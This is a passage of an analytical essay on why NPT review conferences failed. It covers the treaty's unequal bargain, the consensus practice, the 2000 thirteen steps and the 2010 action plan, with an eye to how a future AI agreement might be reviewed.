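# Why the NPT review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 failed, and what that means for reviewing an AI agreement

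## How the treaty is reviewed, and by what rules

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968, came into force in 1970 and now has 191 members, nearly every state in the world. About every five years the members hold a four-week review conference to go over how governments are carrying out the treaty and try to agree on what to do next. Four of the last five conferences ended without agreement on substance. In 2005 the members got stuck on procedure, and according to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy they adopted only a list of participants, officials and documents. The 2015 conference broke down at the end over the Middle East, and the 2022 conference broke down at the end over Ukraine. In May 2026 the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's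 nuclear programme, and the conference president never put his draft forward for adoption. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

Governments that write an agreement on artificial intelligence could run into much the same trouble. The agreement would probably put different duties on the states that lead in the technology than on the rest, its text would become outdated quickly, and its members would want to check regularly whether everyone is meeting their obligations. A periodic review is the obvious solution. The NPT set the precedent for such reviews in multilateral arms control, as Rauf pointed out in *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021). Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), attended NPT meetings for more than thirty years.

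### An unequal bargain

The treaty divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, on the website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs). Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, though France and China joined only in 1992. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

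The non-nuclear-weapon states accepted concrete obligations. Article II bars them from building or acquiring nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the agency checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The original members had to open talks with the agency within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to have a safeguards agreement in force within eighteen months of starting those talks.

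The non-nuclear-weapon states received looser commitments in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI obliges every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to pursue "negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets and provides for no inspections.

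Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, credits Article VI to Mexico and other developing countries. In *The management of NPT diplomacy* (Dhanapala, 2010), he calls the final wording a watered-down version of what they proposed, and perhaps the best they could get from a negotiation that the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. Lawyers still disagree about how much the article requires. *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament* (Hayashi, 2020) describes a range of readings. At one end, Christopher Ford, an American lawyer and official, reads it as a duty to negotiate, with no deadline. The International Court of Justice went much further in a 1996 advisory opinion, reading it as a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

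### What a review is for

The non-nuclear-weapon states insisted on periodic reviews because of this imbalance. According to Rauf, they wanted something to offset the difference between a majority that had to act at once and a few that had made a long-term promise. They also wanted a forum where they could see how the treaty was working and say what they thought of it, and they wanted the reviews to reach conclusions that would lead to further action.

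Article VIII provided for a conference in Geneva five years after the treaty took effect, to review its operation "with a view to assuring" that its purposes and provisions "are being realised". A majority of members could request further conferences at five-year intervals. The article does not specify an agenda, voting rules, or what a review should produce.

The same article makes the treaty very hard to amend. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. The 1968 wording is therefore fixed in practice, and members can adapt the treaty to new circumstances only by agreeing on how to carry it out.

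### The package of 1995

The treaty was not permanent at first. Italy, Germany and other Western European states had refused a permanent obligation in the 1960s. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, they did not want to be bound by it if others went on to develop nuclear weapons. Article X therefore called for a conference after twenty-five years, where a majority of the members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods.

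That conference met in New York in April and May 1995, with 175 of the 178 members present by the count of Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*. It adopted four texts, all of them reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026):

- The extension decision keeps the treaty in force indefinitely.
- The decision on strengthening the review made five-yearly conferences the rule, gave the preparatory meetings substance to discuss as well as procedure, and required conferences to look "forward as well as back".
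- The principles and objectives set out twenty paragraphs of aims for later reviews to measure progress against. They included a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb) for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to cut their arsenals.
- The Middle East resolution, which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sponsored, called for a zone in that region free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

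The four belong together because the last three were concessions made to secure the first. Until 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states could withhold something the nuclear-weapon states badly wanted, by renewing the treaty only for a limited term and making the next renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. Dhanapala recalls that many delegations proposed extensions of varying length, which would have given the Non-Aligned Movement, the large bloc of mostly developing states, the leverage it wanted. The prospect of the extension decision may already have had some effect. A dispute over a test ban had made the 1990 conference fail, and Dhanapala and Rydell judge that the American decision to stop testing and negotiate a ban was crucial in the run-up to 1995.

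The leverage was limited because extension needed only a majority, and Dhanapala found from talking to delegations at the opening that one already existed for indefinite extension. The doubters could still force a divisive vote, which other members very much wanted to avoid. *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the nuclear-weapon states' interest in permanence as a bargaining chip that the other states used to advance the Middle East resolution.

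The states without nuclear weapons could use the treaty's renewal as leverage only once, in 1995. A member may still withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but that is a drastic response to slow disarmament. Their remaining leverage was the review. Rauf recalls "permanence with accountability" as one of the aims of the 1995 bargain, in which the treaty became permanent and the nuclear-weapon states agreed to answer for their record every five years. Members can use a review to embarrass a government or get a new promise from it, but this is much weaker leverage than a renewal date because the treaty stays in force even if the review goes badly.

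### From the first preparatory session to the closing plenary

A full review cycle lasts about three years, from the first preparatory session to the end of the conference. Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova's explainer for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP (2023), describes each stage, and much of the process is based on custom.

The Preparatory Committee, which is open to all members, meets for two weeks in each of the three years before a conference, normally in Vienna, Geneva and New York in turn. It fixes dates, nominates officers and drafts the rules of procedure and the agenda. Since 2000, its last session has also been supposed to make "every effort" to agree on recommendations to the conference, but it has never managed to. Governments do not want to commit to any wording before the real negotiation starts, so the chairs publish summaries on their own authority and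 delegations arrive at the conference with no common text.

The posts also rotate by custom. The non-aligned states nominate the president, with Africa, Asia and Latin America taking turns. Western, Eastern European and non-aligned diplomats each chair one preparatory session and later one of the conference's main committees. Diplomats from the nuclear-weapon states customarily hold none of these posts.

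The conference has to adopt its agenda before it can do much else. The wording matters because it sets the standards members will use to measure performance. The draft agenda for 2026, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), provides for a review "taking into account" the 1995 package, the final document of 2000 and the conclusions of 2010. In 2005, a fight over such wording took up much of the conference.

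Ministers and ambassadors then give opening speeches in the general debate, which lasts three to five days. After that, the work moves to three main committees. Main Committee I covers disarmament and security assurances (promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none). Main Committee II covers safeguards and regional questions, including the Middle East, and Main Committee III covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy and any remaining subjects. Each committee usually sets up a smaller subsidiary body for a subject that needs closer attention, and Rauf says most of the forward-looking commitments come from these bodies.

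The chairs circulate draft reports about a week into the committees' work, and the committees are supposed to send agreed texts to the president by the end of the third week. But when Mukhatzhanova was writing, no main committee had adopted a substantive report since 2000. Even when delegations are close to agreement on peaceful uses, they will not settle that chapter while disarmament is still open, because they can trade a concession in one for a gain in the other. The president therefore has one week to resolve all the disputed issues.

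The president then combines the chairs' papers into a single draft and revises it. Some presidents have taken the hardest passages to a closed group of fifteen to twenty-five influential states, which those left out have criticised as opaque. The president also decides when to circulate the draft. In 2022 a full draft appeared only in the final week, but in 2026 President Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam circulated a "Draft Zero" much earlier (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*).

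On the last day, little happens in the hall while governments decide what they can accept and delegations work out how to avoid blame if there is no agreement. Elbahtimy thinks the president has one strong option at this point, which is to formally present the draft in the closing plenary. Any government that wants to stop it must then object publicly. Viet decided against this in 2026. He told the plenary that the conference could not reach agreement, so no government had to block the text in public.

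### Rule 28 and the habit of consensus

The rules allow the conference to make decisions by vote, without unanimity. Decisions on procedure need a simple majority of those present and voting. Under rule 28, delegations should make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance and hold no vote until they have exhausted those efforts. If a matter still comes to a vote, the president must defer the vote for forty-eight hours and use the time to seek general agreement. A text then passes if two-thirds of the states present and voting support it, as long as those in favour are also a majority of all the states taking part. At the last preparatory session, members agreed to keep the previous conference's rules for 2026, according to the United Nations record.

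Abstentions do not count as votes, which is why the additional majority matters. At a conference of 153 states, the number that attended in 2005, a text needs 102 votes in favour if every state votes. If fifty abstain, two-thirds of the remaining 103 would be only 69, but the text would still need 77, a majority of all 153. One objector could not stop the text in either case, and the nuclear-weapon states do not have the veto they hold over amendments.

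No review conference has used the rule. Members have never voted even on procedure, which requires only a simple majority, although arguments over the agenda stalled both the 2005 conference and a preparatory session in 2007. During the 2005 dispute, the president, Sergio Duarte of Brazil, called consensus "a very important tool in our work" and said he "would not sacrifice that", as Tyson reported in *In light of consensus* (2005).

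The rules do not define consensus. Rauf infers from practice since 1975 that a text has consensus if no member voices an objection to it. This is a lower bar than unanimous support, because a government that dislikes the text can stay silent, but it still allows a single delegation to block a document by objecting.

Mukhatzhanova gives two reasons why members put up with this. The first is that negotiations usually run to the last evening, when fewer than forty-eight hours remain. That explains little by itself, because a president who meant to hold a vote could close the drafting two days early. The second, stronger reason is that members fear a vote would weaken whatever they adopted and damage the treaty in the long run. Dhanapala similarly argued in 1995 that voting would expose the membership as "a house divided". He also concedes that the practice lets one delegation or a small group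 obstruct everyone else.

The 1995 conference came closer to a vote than any other, because Article X required a decision by a majority of the members. Delegations could not agree whether the ballot should be secret, as most non-aligned states wanted, or open, as the Western group preferred. Dhanapala avoided the question by drafting a decision that recorded the existence of a majority for indefinite extension. His first version noted a consensus that this majority existed. Some non-aligned delegations refused to be part of any consensus, so he cut the word, and the adopted text extends the treaty "as a majority exists". Those delegations could not deny that the majority existed, and the conference adopted the whole package without a vote.

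### What legal force a final document has

A final document does not amend the treaty, and it is unclear whether it can settle what the treaty means. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about its interpretation. In a 2014 post on the blog Arms Control Law, *My 2011 Book Favorably Cited by International Law Commission Report*, the legal scholar Daniel Joyner restated his argument that final documents adopted by consensus can contain such agreements. If he is right, the disarmament steps that members agreed in 2000 and 2010 help to define the "effective measures" of Article VI, and a nuclear-weapon state that ignores them may be breaking the treaty. The Marshall Islands made a similar argument when it took the United Kingdom to the International Court of Justice.

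Hayashi thinks the argument fails, for two reasons. The first is that an interpretive agreement has to come from all the parties, and only 158 of 187 attended in 2000 and 172 of 190 in 2010. She acknowledges a reasonable reply, that absent states may accept a decision by not objecting to it afterwards. Her second reason is harder to answer. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that a conference decision counts only in so far as it expresses "agreement in substance", whatever the procedure used. There was no such agreement on disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states from several regions, treats the agreed steps as necessary for carrying out Article VI, while the nuclear-weapon states treat them at most as a list of options.

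Even if Joyner is right, the legal effect would be weaker than it seems, because the International Law Commission (2014) held in a provisional text that an interpretive agreement must be taken into account but "need not be legally binding". A final document is most safely described as a political commitment that later conferences can use as a yardstick and that carries some disputed weight in interpreting the treaty.

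This gives members a further reason to avoid voting. Hayashi reads the law to mean that even a vast majority cannot form an interpretive agreement if a minority opposes it. If two-thirds of the members adopted a disarmament text over the objections of the nuclear-weapon states, it would lack the legal weight that consensus might have given it, and the governments meant to act on it would already have rejected it.

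### The record since 1975

| Conference | What the members agreed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration by consensus | Largely the president's own draft; delegations attached reservations and interpretations |
| 1980 | No final declaration | Deadlock over disarmament and a test ban |
| 1985 | Final declaration by consensus | The text itself records the disagreement over a test ban |
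| 1990 | No final declaration | Deadlock over a test ban |
| 1995 | Three decisions and the Middle East resolution, without a vote | No agreed review of the previous five years |
| 2000 | Complete final document by consensus | Covers past and future, including thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | Procedural document only | Long dispute over the agenda |
| 2010 | Action plan of 64 points by consensus | The review of the past is the president's own text |
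| 2015 | Procedural document only | Dispute over the Middle East zone |
| 2022 (postponed from 2020) | Procedural document only | Dispute over Ukraine |
| 2026 | Nothing on substance | The president did not put his fourth draft forward for adoption |

Sources disagree on how to classify the 1995 conference. The Acronym Institute stresses that it failed to agree a declaration on how members had carried out the treaty since 1990, mainly because of disputes over disarmament, which would group it with 1980 and 1990. Rauf leaves it out of his list of conferences that ended without consensus, and UNIDIR classes it with 2010 as a "partial consensus". If failure means reaching no agreement on substance, 1995 was a large success, and six of the eleven conferences failed. Only the 2000 conference agreed both an assessment of the past five years and a programme for the next five, as the 1995 decision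 on reviews calls for.

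## Writing commitments that can be checked later: the agreements of 2000 and 2010

Article VI requires members to negotiate towards disarmament, but it sets nothing that a later conference can measure. The conferences of 2000 and 2010 tried to fix this with lists of specific commitments, which governments still cite against one another. Negotiators reached consensus on both lists partly by removing dates and adding conditions, which made the commitments easier to accept but harder to check.

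### The coalition and the five nuclear powers

Few delegations expected much when the 2000 conference opened in New York on 24 April. In October 1999 the US Senate had voted against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which members had asked for in 1995 and which had been open for signature since 1996. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. American plans for a national missile defence alarmed Russia and China because the plans threatened the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had strictly limited such defences.

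The bad outlook may have helped the 2000 conference reach agreement. Rebecca Johnson, who directed the Acronym Institute and attended all four weeks, argues in *The 2000 NPT Review Conference* (2000) that even the nuclear-weapon states feared a collapse would damage the treaty and suit India and Pakistan. Russia had also put pressure on Washington shortly before the conference by ratifying the CTBT and START II, a treaty with the United States to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Clinton administration, weakened by the Senate vote, had spent months briefing other governments on its disarmament record.

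The five nuclear-weapon states first dealt with their own disagreements. In the Arms Control Association's *Observations From the 2000 NPT Review Conference* (2000), Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation, describes months of meetings, chaired by France, and a rule of "no surprises". On 1 May the five issued a joint statement that referred to "preserving and strengthening" the ABM Treaty. None of them had changed position on missile defence, and Wulf calls this "papering over" the disagreement. But the statement meant that the dispute was unlikely to make the conference fail.

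The five bargained mainly with the New Agenda Coalition, then made up of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden. The coalition wanted the five to give an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely, and to begin accelerated negotiations between 2000 and 2005. It also brought a list of smaller steps it was willing to negotiate. Rauf (2000), in *An Unequivocal Success*, places the coalition between America's allies, who asked for much less, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which wanted a timetable for disarmament. He thinks this position made it the most credible group to negotiate with.

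The five nuclear-weapon states tried to pre-empt the coalition's demand for an undertaking to eliminate nuclear weapons. In a joint statement, they declared an "unequivocal commitment" to the ultimate goals of eliminating nuclear weapons and of general and complete disarmament, which includes conventional weapons. This sounded almost the same as the coalition's phrase, but an undertaking to eliminate the weapons promises a result, whereas a government can hold an ultimate goal indefinitely without acting on it, particularly if nuclear disarmament has to wait for every other kind.

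By 11 May Clive Pearson of New Zealand, who chaired the subsidiary body on disarmament, had a draft of seventeen paragraphs. Russia had insisted on four references to "strategic stability", each of which made an action conditional. The draft was stuck, so the coalition and the five nuclear-weapon states began meeting privately on 13 May, with a Norwegian diplomat moderating. Johnson believes the United States made the first approach, though participants dispute this.

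By 17 May the twelve governments agreed on most points but were stuck on four. France and Russia resisted the unequivocal undertaking. Russia did not want to discuss tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons, China did not want to promise openness about its arsenal, and France disliked a passage that drew all five nuclear-weapon states into the disarmament process. The conference president, Abdallah Baali of Algeria, then made the twelve show their draft to the other delegations and warned that they would have to explain themselves the next day if they were still stuck.

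Russia gave way on the morning of 18 May, partly because it did not want to be blamed for a failure after the applause for its ratifications. A typing error also played a part. The others had accepted a Russian request to mention strategic stability in the opening line of the steps, but the typed draft left it out, and Russia accepted the draft as it stood. France followed. China took another day and obtained a phrase describing openness as a "voluntary confidence-building measure".

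To get the undertaking, the coalition dropped its demand for accelerated negotiations in 2000–2005, to which the United Kingdom had objected, and its call to stop producing fissile material for weapons. Five NATO members, Japan and Australia also failed to get the target dates they wanted for the CTBT and for a treaty on fissile material. Some of these allies were angry that the five nuclear-weapon states had bargained with the coalition without them. Members welcomed the CTBT ratifications so far and called on the sixteen states still needed for its entry into force to ratify it, but did not mention the US Senate's rejection of the treaty.

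British and American officials played down the result within days. Geoff Hoon, the British defence secretary, told the BBC there was "no specific timetable agreed" and that everything depended on the other nuclear powers doing the same.

### A paragraph about Iraq

The agreement on disarmament nearly failed over one paragraph about the Middle East. Egypt and other Arab states wanted the final document to name Israel as the only state in the region outside the treaty. The United States agreed on condition that the document also dealt with Iraq, a member that had violated the treaty. In resolution 687 of 1991, the Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but inspections under the resolution had stopped in December 1998. Iraq said it was complying fully. Because members decide by consensus, Iraq could respond to criticism by blocking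 the whole document, including the agreement on disarmament.

American diplomats had orders not to meet the Iraqis, so Christopher Westdal of Canada carried drafts between the two delegations in separate rooms. Ten minutes before midnight on the last day, 19 May, Baali stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a conference run past its deadline. During the night, some delegates urged him to declare failure and others suggested a vote or "consensus minus one", which would have ignored Iraq's objection, but he held out for consensus. Another proposal was for the five nuclear-weapon states to publish the disarmament steps as their own statement. France, Russia and China refused because they had accepted the steps only as part of the whole package.

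The agreed paragraph notes that since the inspections stopped, the IAEA "has not been in a position to provide any assurance" that Iraq was complying with resolution 687. This wording describes what the inspectors could confirm and leaves open whether Iraq had broken its obligations, so Iraq avoided a finding against it. The paragraph also acknowledges that IAEA inspectors had recently visited. The United States got its reference to resolution 687 and removed a mention of Iraq's "full cooperation" with the visit.

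Accounts differ on who caused the delay. Wulf writes that Iraq was isolated and would accept only a harmless reference to safeguards until it could consult its government in the morning. Rauf reports that Iraq accepted a Canadian draft before dawn and that the United States agreed only later, after Washington intervened. Johnson writes that few delegations understood why the Americans were still haggling over details, and that some suspected them of wanting the conference to fail with Iraq taking the blame. In both Rauf's and Johnson's accounts, the last concession had to come from Washington, so Wulf's version looks incomplete.

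Westdal announced the agreement just after three in the afternoon, according to the NPT Review Conference's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2000). After members adopted the document, the Iraqi delegate said his country had not opposed consensus but had reservations about the paragraph. Wulf concluded that a state found to have violated the treaty should take no part in decisions until it complies again, but members have never adopted such a rule.

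### The thirteen steps

The NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000) lists the thirteen steps in paragraph 15 of its section on Article VI. The table sorts them by whether a later conference could use public facts to tell if a step had happened, and shows what has happened since.

| Step | Could a later conference check it? | Record up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early entry into force of the CTBT | Yes, but no date | Not in force |
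| 2. No nuclear test explosions until then | Yes, at any time | None of the five declared a test from 2000 to 2025 |
| 3. Negotiations on a ban on fissile material for weapons | Yes, with five years as the aim | Negotiations never began |
| 4. A body on nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament | Yes, "immediate" | Bodies for discussion only, from 2018 |
| 5. Irreversible disarmament as a principle | No | No agreed measure |
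| 6. Unequivocal undertaking to eliminate arsenals | No, because it has no date | All five keep and modernise their weapons |
| 7. START II in force, START III concluded, ABM Treaty preserved | Yes, but no date | All three parts failed |
| 8. Completion of the Trilateral Initiative | Yes, but no date | Ended in 2002, never put into practice |
| 9. Six measures, including cuts, openness and lower alert levels | No amounts or dates | Large American and Russian cuts, Chinese growth |
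| 10. Surplus fissile material under international verification | Only in part, because each state decides what is surplus | Russia suspended a plutonium agreement with the United States in 2016 |
| 11. General and complete disarmament as the final objective | No | No agreed measure |
| 12. Regular reports by all members | Yes, but no interval or format | Irregular, though all five reported in 2014 |
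| 13. Better means of verifying disarmament | No | Research by groups of states |

By this sorting, seven of the thirteen steps have a usable test. Wulf counts eighteen measures because he treats the six parts of step 9 separately, and on his count a clear majority have no usable test. The Trilateral Initiative in step 8 was a project in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how inspectors could verify material from dismantled weapons without learning design secrets.

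Step 9 is the hardest to use in a review because it makes the broadest promises and attaches the most conditions to them. The five nuclear-weapon states are to act in a way that "promotes international stability" and to respect "undiminished security for all". China's phrase makes openness voluntary. Britain and France added that all five would join the disarmament process "as soon as appropriate", which leaves the timing to them. A government that has done nothing under step 9 can say that conditions were not yet right, and a review conference cannot prove otherwise.

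Step 3 is the only step that mentions a number of years, and even that timeline was not binding. NPT members urged the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva, to agree a work programme that included talks on fissile material "with a view to their conclusion within five years". The Conference decides by consensus, and its members include India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT. If talks did not start, each NPT member could blame someone else, as China was already doing. China would accept talks only alongside work on preventing an arms race in outer space, which the United States refused to negotiate, and it told the closing meeting that an artificial time frame would be unreasonable and impracticable.

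China reasonably argued that a date does little good when nobody knows whether talks can begin, but that argument does not apply to steps a government controls by itself. The members could have set a date for national reports, or asked each of the five nuclear-weapon states to declare by a certain year how many warheads it had. Neither step would have required agreement in Geneva. Johnson judged at the time that without target dates these states had "too much wiggle room".

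### The 64 actions of 2010

The 2005 conference failed partly because the United States would not treat the 2000 outcome as a standard for the review. By 2010 the politics had improved. President Obama had endorsed a world without nuclear weapons, and in April he and President Medvedev of Russia signed New START, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Harald Müller, a German political scientist who was an adviser in his country's delegation, writes in *Der nukleare Nichtverbreitungsvertrag nach der Überprüfung* (2010) that members wanted above all to avoid a second failure in a row.

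The resulting plan has 64 numbered actions. Actions 1 to 22 concern disarmament, 23 to 46 non-proliferation, and 47 to 64 the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A separate part without numbers deals with the Middle East and calls for a regional conference in 2012. The campaigners in CNDP's *NPT Analysis of Outcome* (2017), an Indian anti-nuclear coalition, describe the time limits as "mild". All 64 actions were supposed to be achievable by 2015, but only five of them name a date or period of their own:

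- Under Action 5 the nuclear-weapon states were to report in 2014 on a series of disarmament measures, and the 2015 conference was to take stock.
- Under Action 12 the states that had ratified the CTBT were to report in 2011 on progress towards bringing it into force.
- Actions 7 and 15 both invited the UN Secretary-General to hold the same high-level meeting in September 2010 to help the Conference on Disarmament.
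- Action 55 encouraged contributions to a fund meant to raise 100 million dollars for the IAEA's work over five years.

Four of the five actions set a date for a meeting or a report, the fifth sets a period for voluntary payments, and none sets a date for reducing weapons.

Other actions set no deadline but can still be checked. Action 10 commits the nuclear-weapon states to ratify the CTBT, and a later conference can look up whether they have. Action 25 urges eighteen members, which it does not list, to bring their safeguards agreements into force, so anyone can count how many have yet to do so.

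The verbs in these commitments matter as much as the dates, because a state can ignore encouragement without breaking a promise. In Action 4, as reproduced in the Australian foreign ministry's (DFAT's) *2010 NPT Review Conference 64 point action plan*, Russia and the United States "commit to seek" the early entry into force of New START, but "are encouraged to continue" discussions on deeper cuts afterwards. In Action 22, the NPT Review Conference (2010) merely encouraged all states to follow the recommendations of a UN study on disarmament education.

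An early draft on disarmament had stronger language. It called for the nuclear-weapon states to open consultations by 2011 and for the Secretary-General to convene a conference in 2014 on a road map for eliminating nuclear weapons. The adopted text included neither date. The Non-Aligned Movement had also wanted immediate talks on a nuclear weapons convention, a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons outright, as an existing treaty bans chemical weapons. The adopted text mentions such a convention in passing but does not call for negotiations. Only fifteen states, including Germany, took part in the closing negotiations, where, according to Müller, the plan took shape.

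Negotiators weakened proposals on non-proliferation as well as disarmament. Western states had wanted to make the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access and more information, the standard for every member, but the final plan only encourages states to adopt it. The plan also omits a proposal by Western states and Russia for dealing with countries that withdraw from the treaty. Müller sees this as an exchange in which the nuclear-weapon states gave up stricter non-proliferation rules and the non-aligned states gave up their disarmament demands, because each side was spared heavier obligations of its own. He calls the outcome a compromise at the lowest common denominator.

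### The president's review and the question of Iran

In 2010 the members could agree on a plan but not on an assessment of the past five years, so the president, Libran Cabactulan of the Philippines, divided the document in two. The assessment is the first part of the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) and, according to a footnote to its title, "is the responsibility of the President". The plan, a list of 64 actions, follows under a separate heading as conclusions and recommendations. Members adopted the whole document without objection, but only the second part has wording they all agreed on.

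This let a government join consensus on the plan without endorsing the president's account of its behaviour. It also preserved much of what delegations had argued, because the president could record a view without claiming that everyone shared it. On the Additional Protocol, for example, he wrote that "numerous States" considered its measures an integral part of the safeguards system. But a later conference cannot treat the assessment as an agreed finding, so the members had adopted new commitments without a shared judgement of how they had kept the earlier ones.

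The division also helped with Iran, which had withheld information about its nuclear programme from the IAEA for years and was defying binding Security Council resolutions. Like Iraq in 2000, Iran could block criticism of itself. The president's review notes the concerns of "numerous States parties" about non-compliance and their calls on the states responsible to return to full compliance, but it names no state in that passage. Elsewhere it adds that members should respond to such concerns "by diplomatic means". Müller reads the agreed plan's general call for strict compliance as its only reference to Iran, and an indirect one.

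Iraq had fared worse in 2000, when the document named it. One reason was that the United States had tied the language on Iraq to a passage the Arab states badly wanted, so Iraq's neighbours stood to lose that passage if Iraq refused. Müller also observed that in 2010 the non-aligned states largely shielded Iran, though they lost patience when it pushed extreme positions. North Korea was absent from the 2000 conference, and the paragraph on its safeguards violations met little opposition.

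### What became of the commitments

The United States broke with the 2000 list first. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia declared the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never come into force. START III was never concluded. So a step that the five nuclear-weapon states had worked out among themselves in the first week of the conference failed completely in about two years. The ABM Treaty's terms allowed the withdrawal, and no conference could penalise it.

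Of the seven steps that could be checked, four had failed outright by 2026: the CTBT, the fissile material negotiations, the strategic arms treaties and the Trilateral Initiative. Two others, the regular reports and the disarmament body in Geneva, had partial results. The halt to nuclear testing lasted longest. The five nuclear-weapon states had already stopped testing before 2000, so they could meet that step by continuing a policy they had chosen.

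The CTBT can enter into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it. In 2000, sixteen of them had not. By 2012 the number was down to eight, including the United States and China, and it rose to nine in 2023 when Russia withdrew its ratification. In 2010 all five nuclear-weapon states undertook to ratify the treaty, and three had already done so. Now only France and the United Kingdom have. The Conference on Disarmament agreed in 2009 on a work programme that included talks on fissile material, but Pakistan then prevented the conference from carrying it out. The 2010 plan repeated the call for the talks to start immediately, and they have still not begun.

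New START did better. It came into force in February 2011, which fulfilled the first half of Action 4, and the United States and Russia met its limits by 2018. The second half encouraged them to go further, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. The world total of warheads fell from more than 20,000 in 2010 to about 12,000 in 2025, mainly because the two countries dismantled retired weapons. China's arsenal more than doubled over the same period. Because the plan gives no amounts for reductions, Russia and the United States could cite the falling total as proof of progress, while other states could cite the modernisation of the remaining weapons as proof of the opposite.

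The dated actions were carried out more often than the undated ones. The Secretary-General held his meeting in September 2010, the CTBT states met in 2011, and all five nuclear-weapon states submitted reports in 2014 under a common set of headings, though China did not include its number of warheads. The major exception is the Middle East conference, which was due in 2012 but did not take place that year. Dates seem to have worked when a government could meet them on its own and without giving up much, which is also why the five states were willing to accept them.

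Two organisations published scorecards of the plan. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will tracked all 64 actions, while the James Martin Center concentrated on the 22 about disarmament. Both compared the wording of each action with what governments had reported and done. Reaching Critical Will found that disarmament lagged far behind the other two parts. This result needs careful interpretation, because the group had to decide for itself what counted as progress wherever the plan gave no test, and an action that merely encourages something is easier to mark as fulfilled than one that requires a treaty.

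Still, the difference between disarmament and safeguards does not depend on the scoring. The IAEA, an independent agency, publishes which states have safeguards agreements in force, drawing on its own dealings with governments. Only a handful of the eighteen NPT members that had none in 2010 still lack one, and the number of states applying an Additional Protocol has risen from 102 to about 140. No comparable agency tracks disarmament, and the five nuclear-weapon states report on themselves and choose what to include.

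### A road map or a promise

Governments have disagreed about what these lists commit them to since the week the first one appeared. Rauf noted in 2000 that the five nuclear-weapon states were already retreating in Geneva, and warned that this would cause more trouble than before because members now had official benchmarks to measure it against. Wulf wrote that November that the final document was "a political commitment by the nuclear-weapon states to make their best efforts", and that progress on all eighteen measures by 2005 was highly unlikely. In 2004, the last preparatory session before the 2005 conference broke up in disarray over whether to frame the review by the 2000 outcome (Johnson 2004, *Report on the 2004 NPT PrepCom*). At the conference, according to Müller, the United States and France refused to accept that the steps were even politically binding.

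The disarmament chapter of the 2010 plan builds on the steps agreed in 2000, and Action 5 commits the five nuclear-weapon states to "accelerate concrete progress" on them. In 2015, however, the five jointly described the plan as a "road map" and its contents as "recommendations". In *The 2015 NPT Review Conference Failure* (2015), Oliver Meier, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, reads this as an attempt to turn specific obligations into long-term goals. He holds that the pledges are politically binding.

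The heading over the 64 actions calls them "conclusions and recommendations", so the five did not invent the term. But many of the actions use the word "commit", and the five bargained hard over where it would appear. They evidently thought it meant more than "are encouraged". Meier is therefore right about the actions in which the nuclear-weapon states commit themselves, but the five have a fair case on the many that only encourage.

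A later conference could have resolved this by going through the plan and recording which actions the members had carried out. The 2015 conference was supposed to do this under Action 5. Its draft document contained nineteen further actions on disarmament, though Meier found no ambitious new benchmarks or timelines among them, and the conference did not adopt the document. The conferences of 2022 and 2026 adopted no assessment either. The 2010 plan, written to be achievable by 2015, is still the most recent set of disarmament commitments that all participating members have accepted, and they have never agreed on how much of it they have carried out.

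## Agreeing what to review against: the 2005 conference

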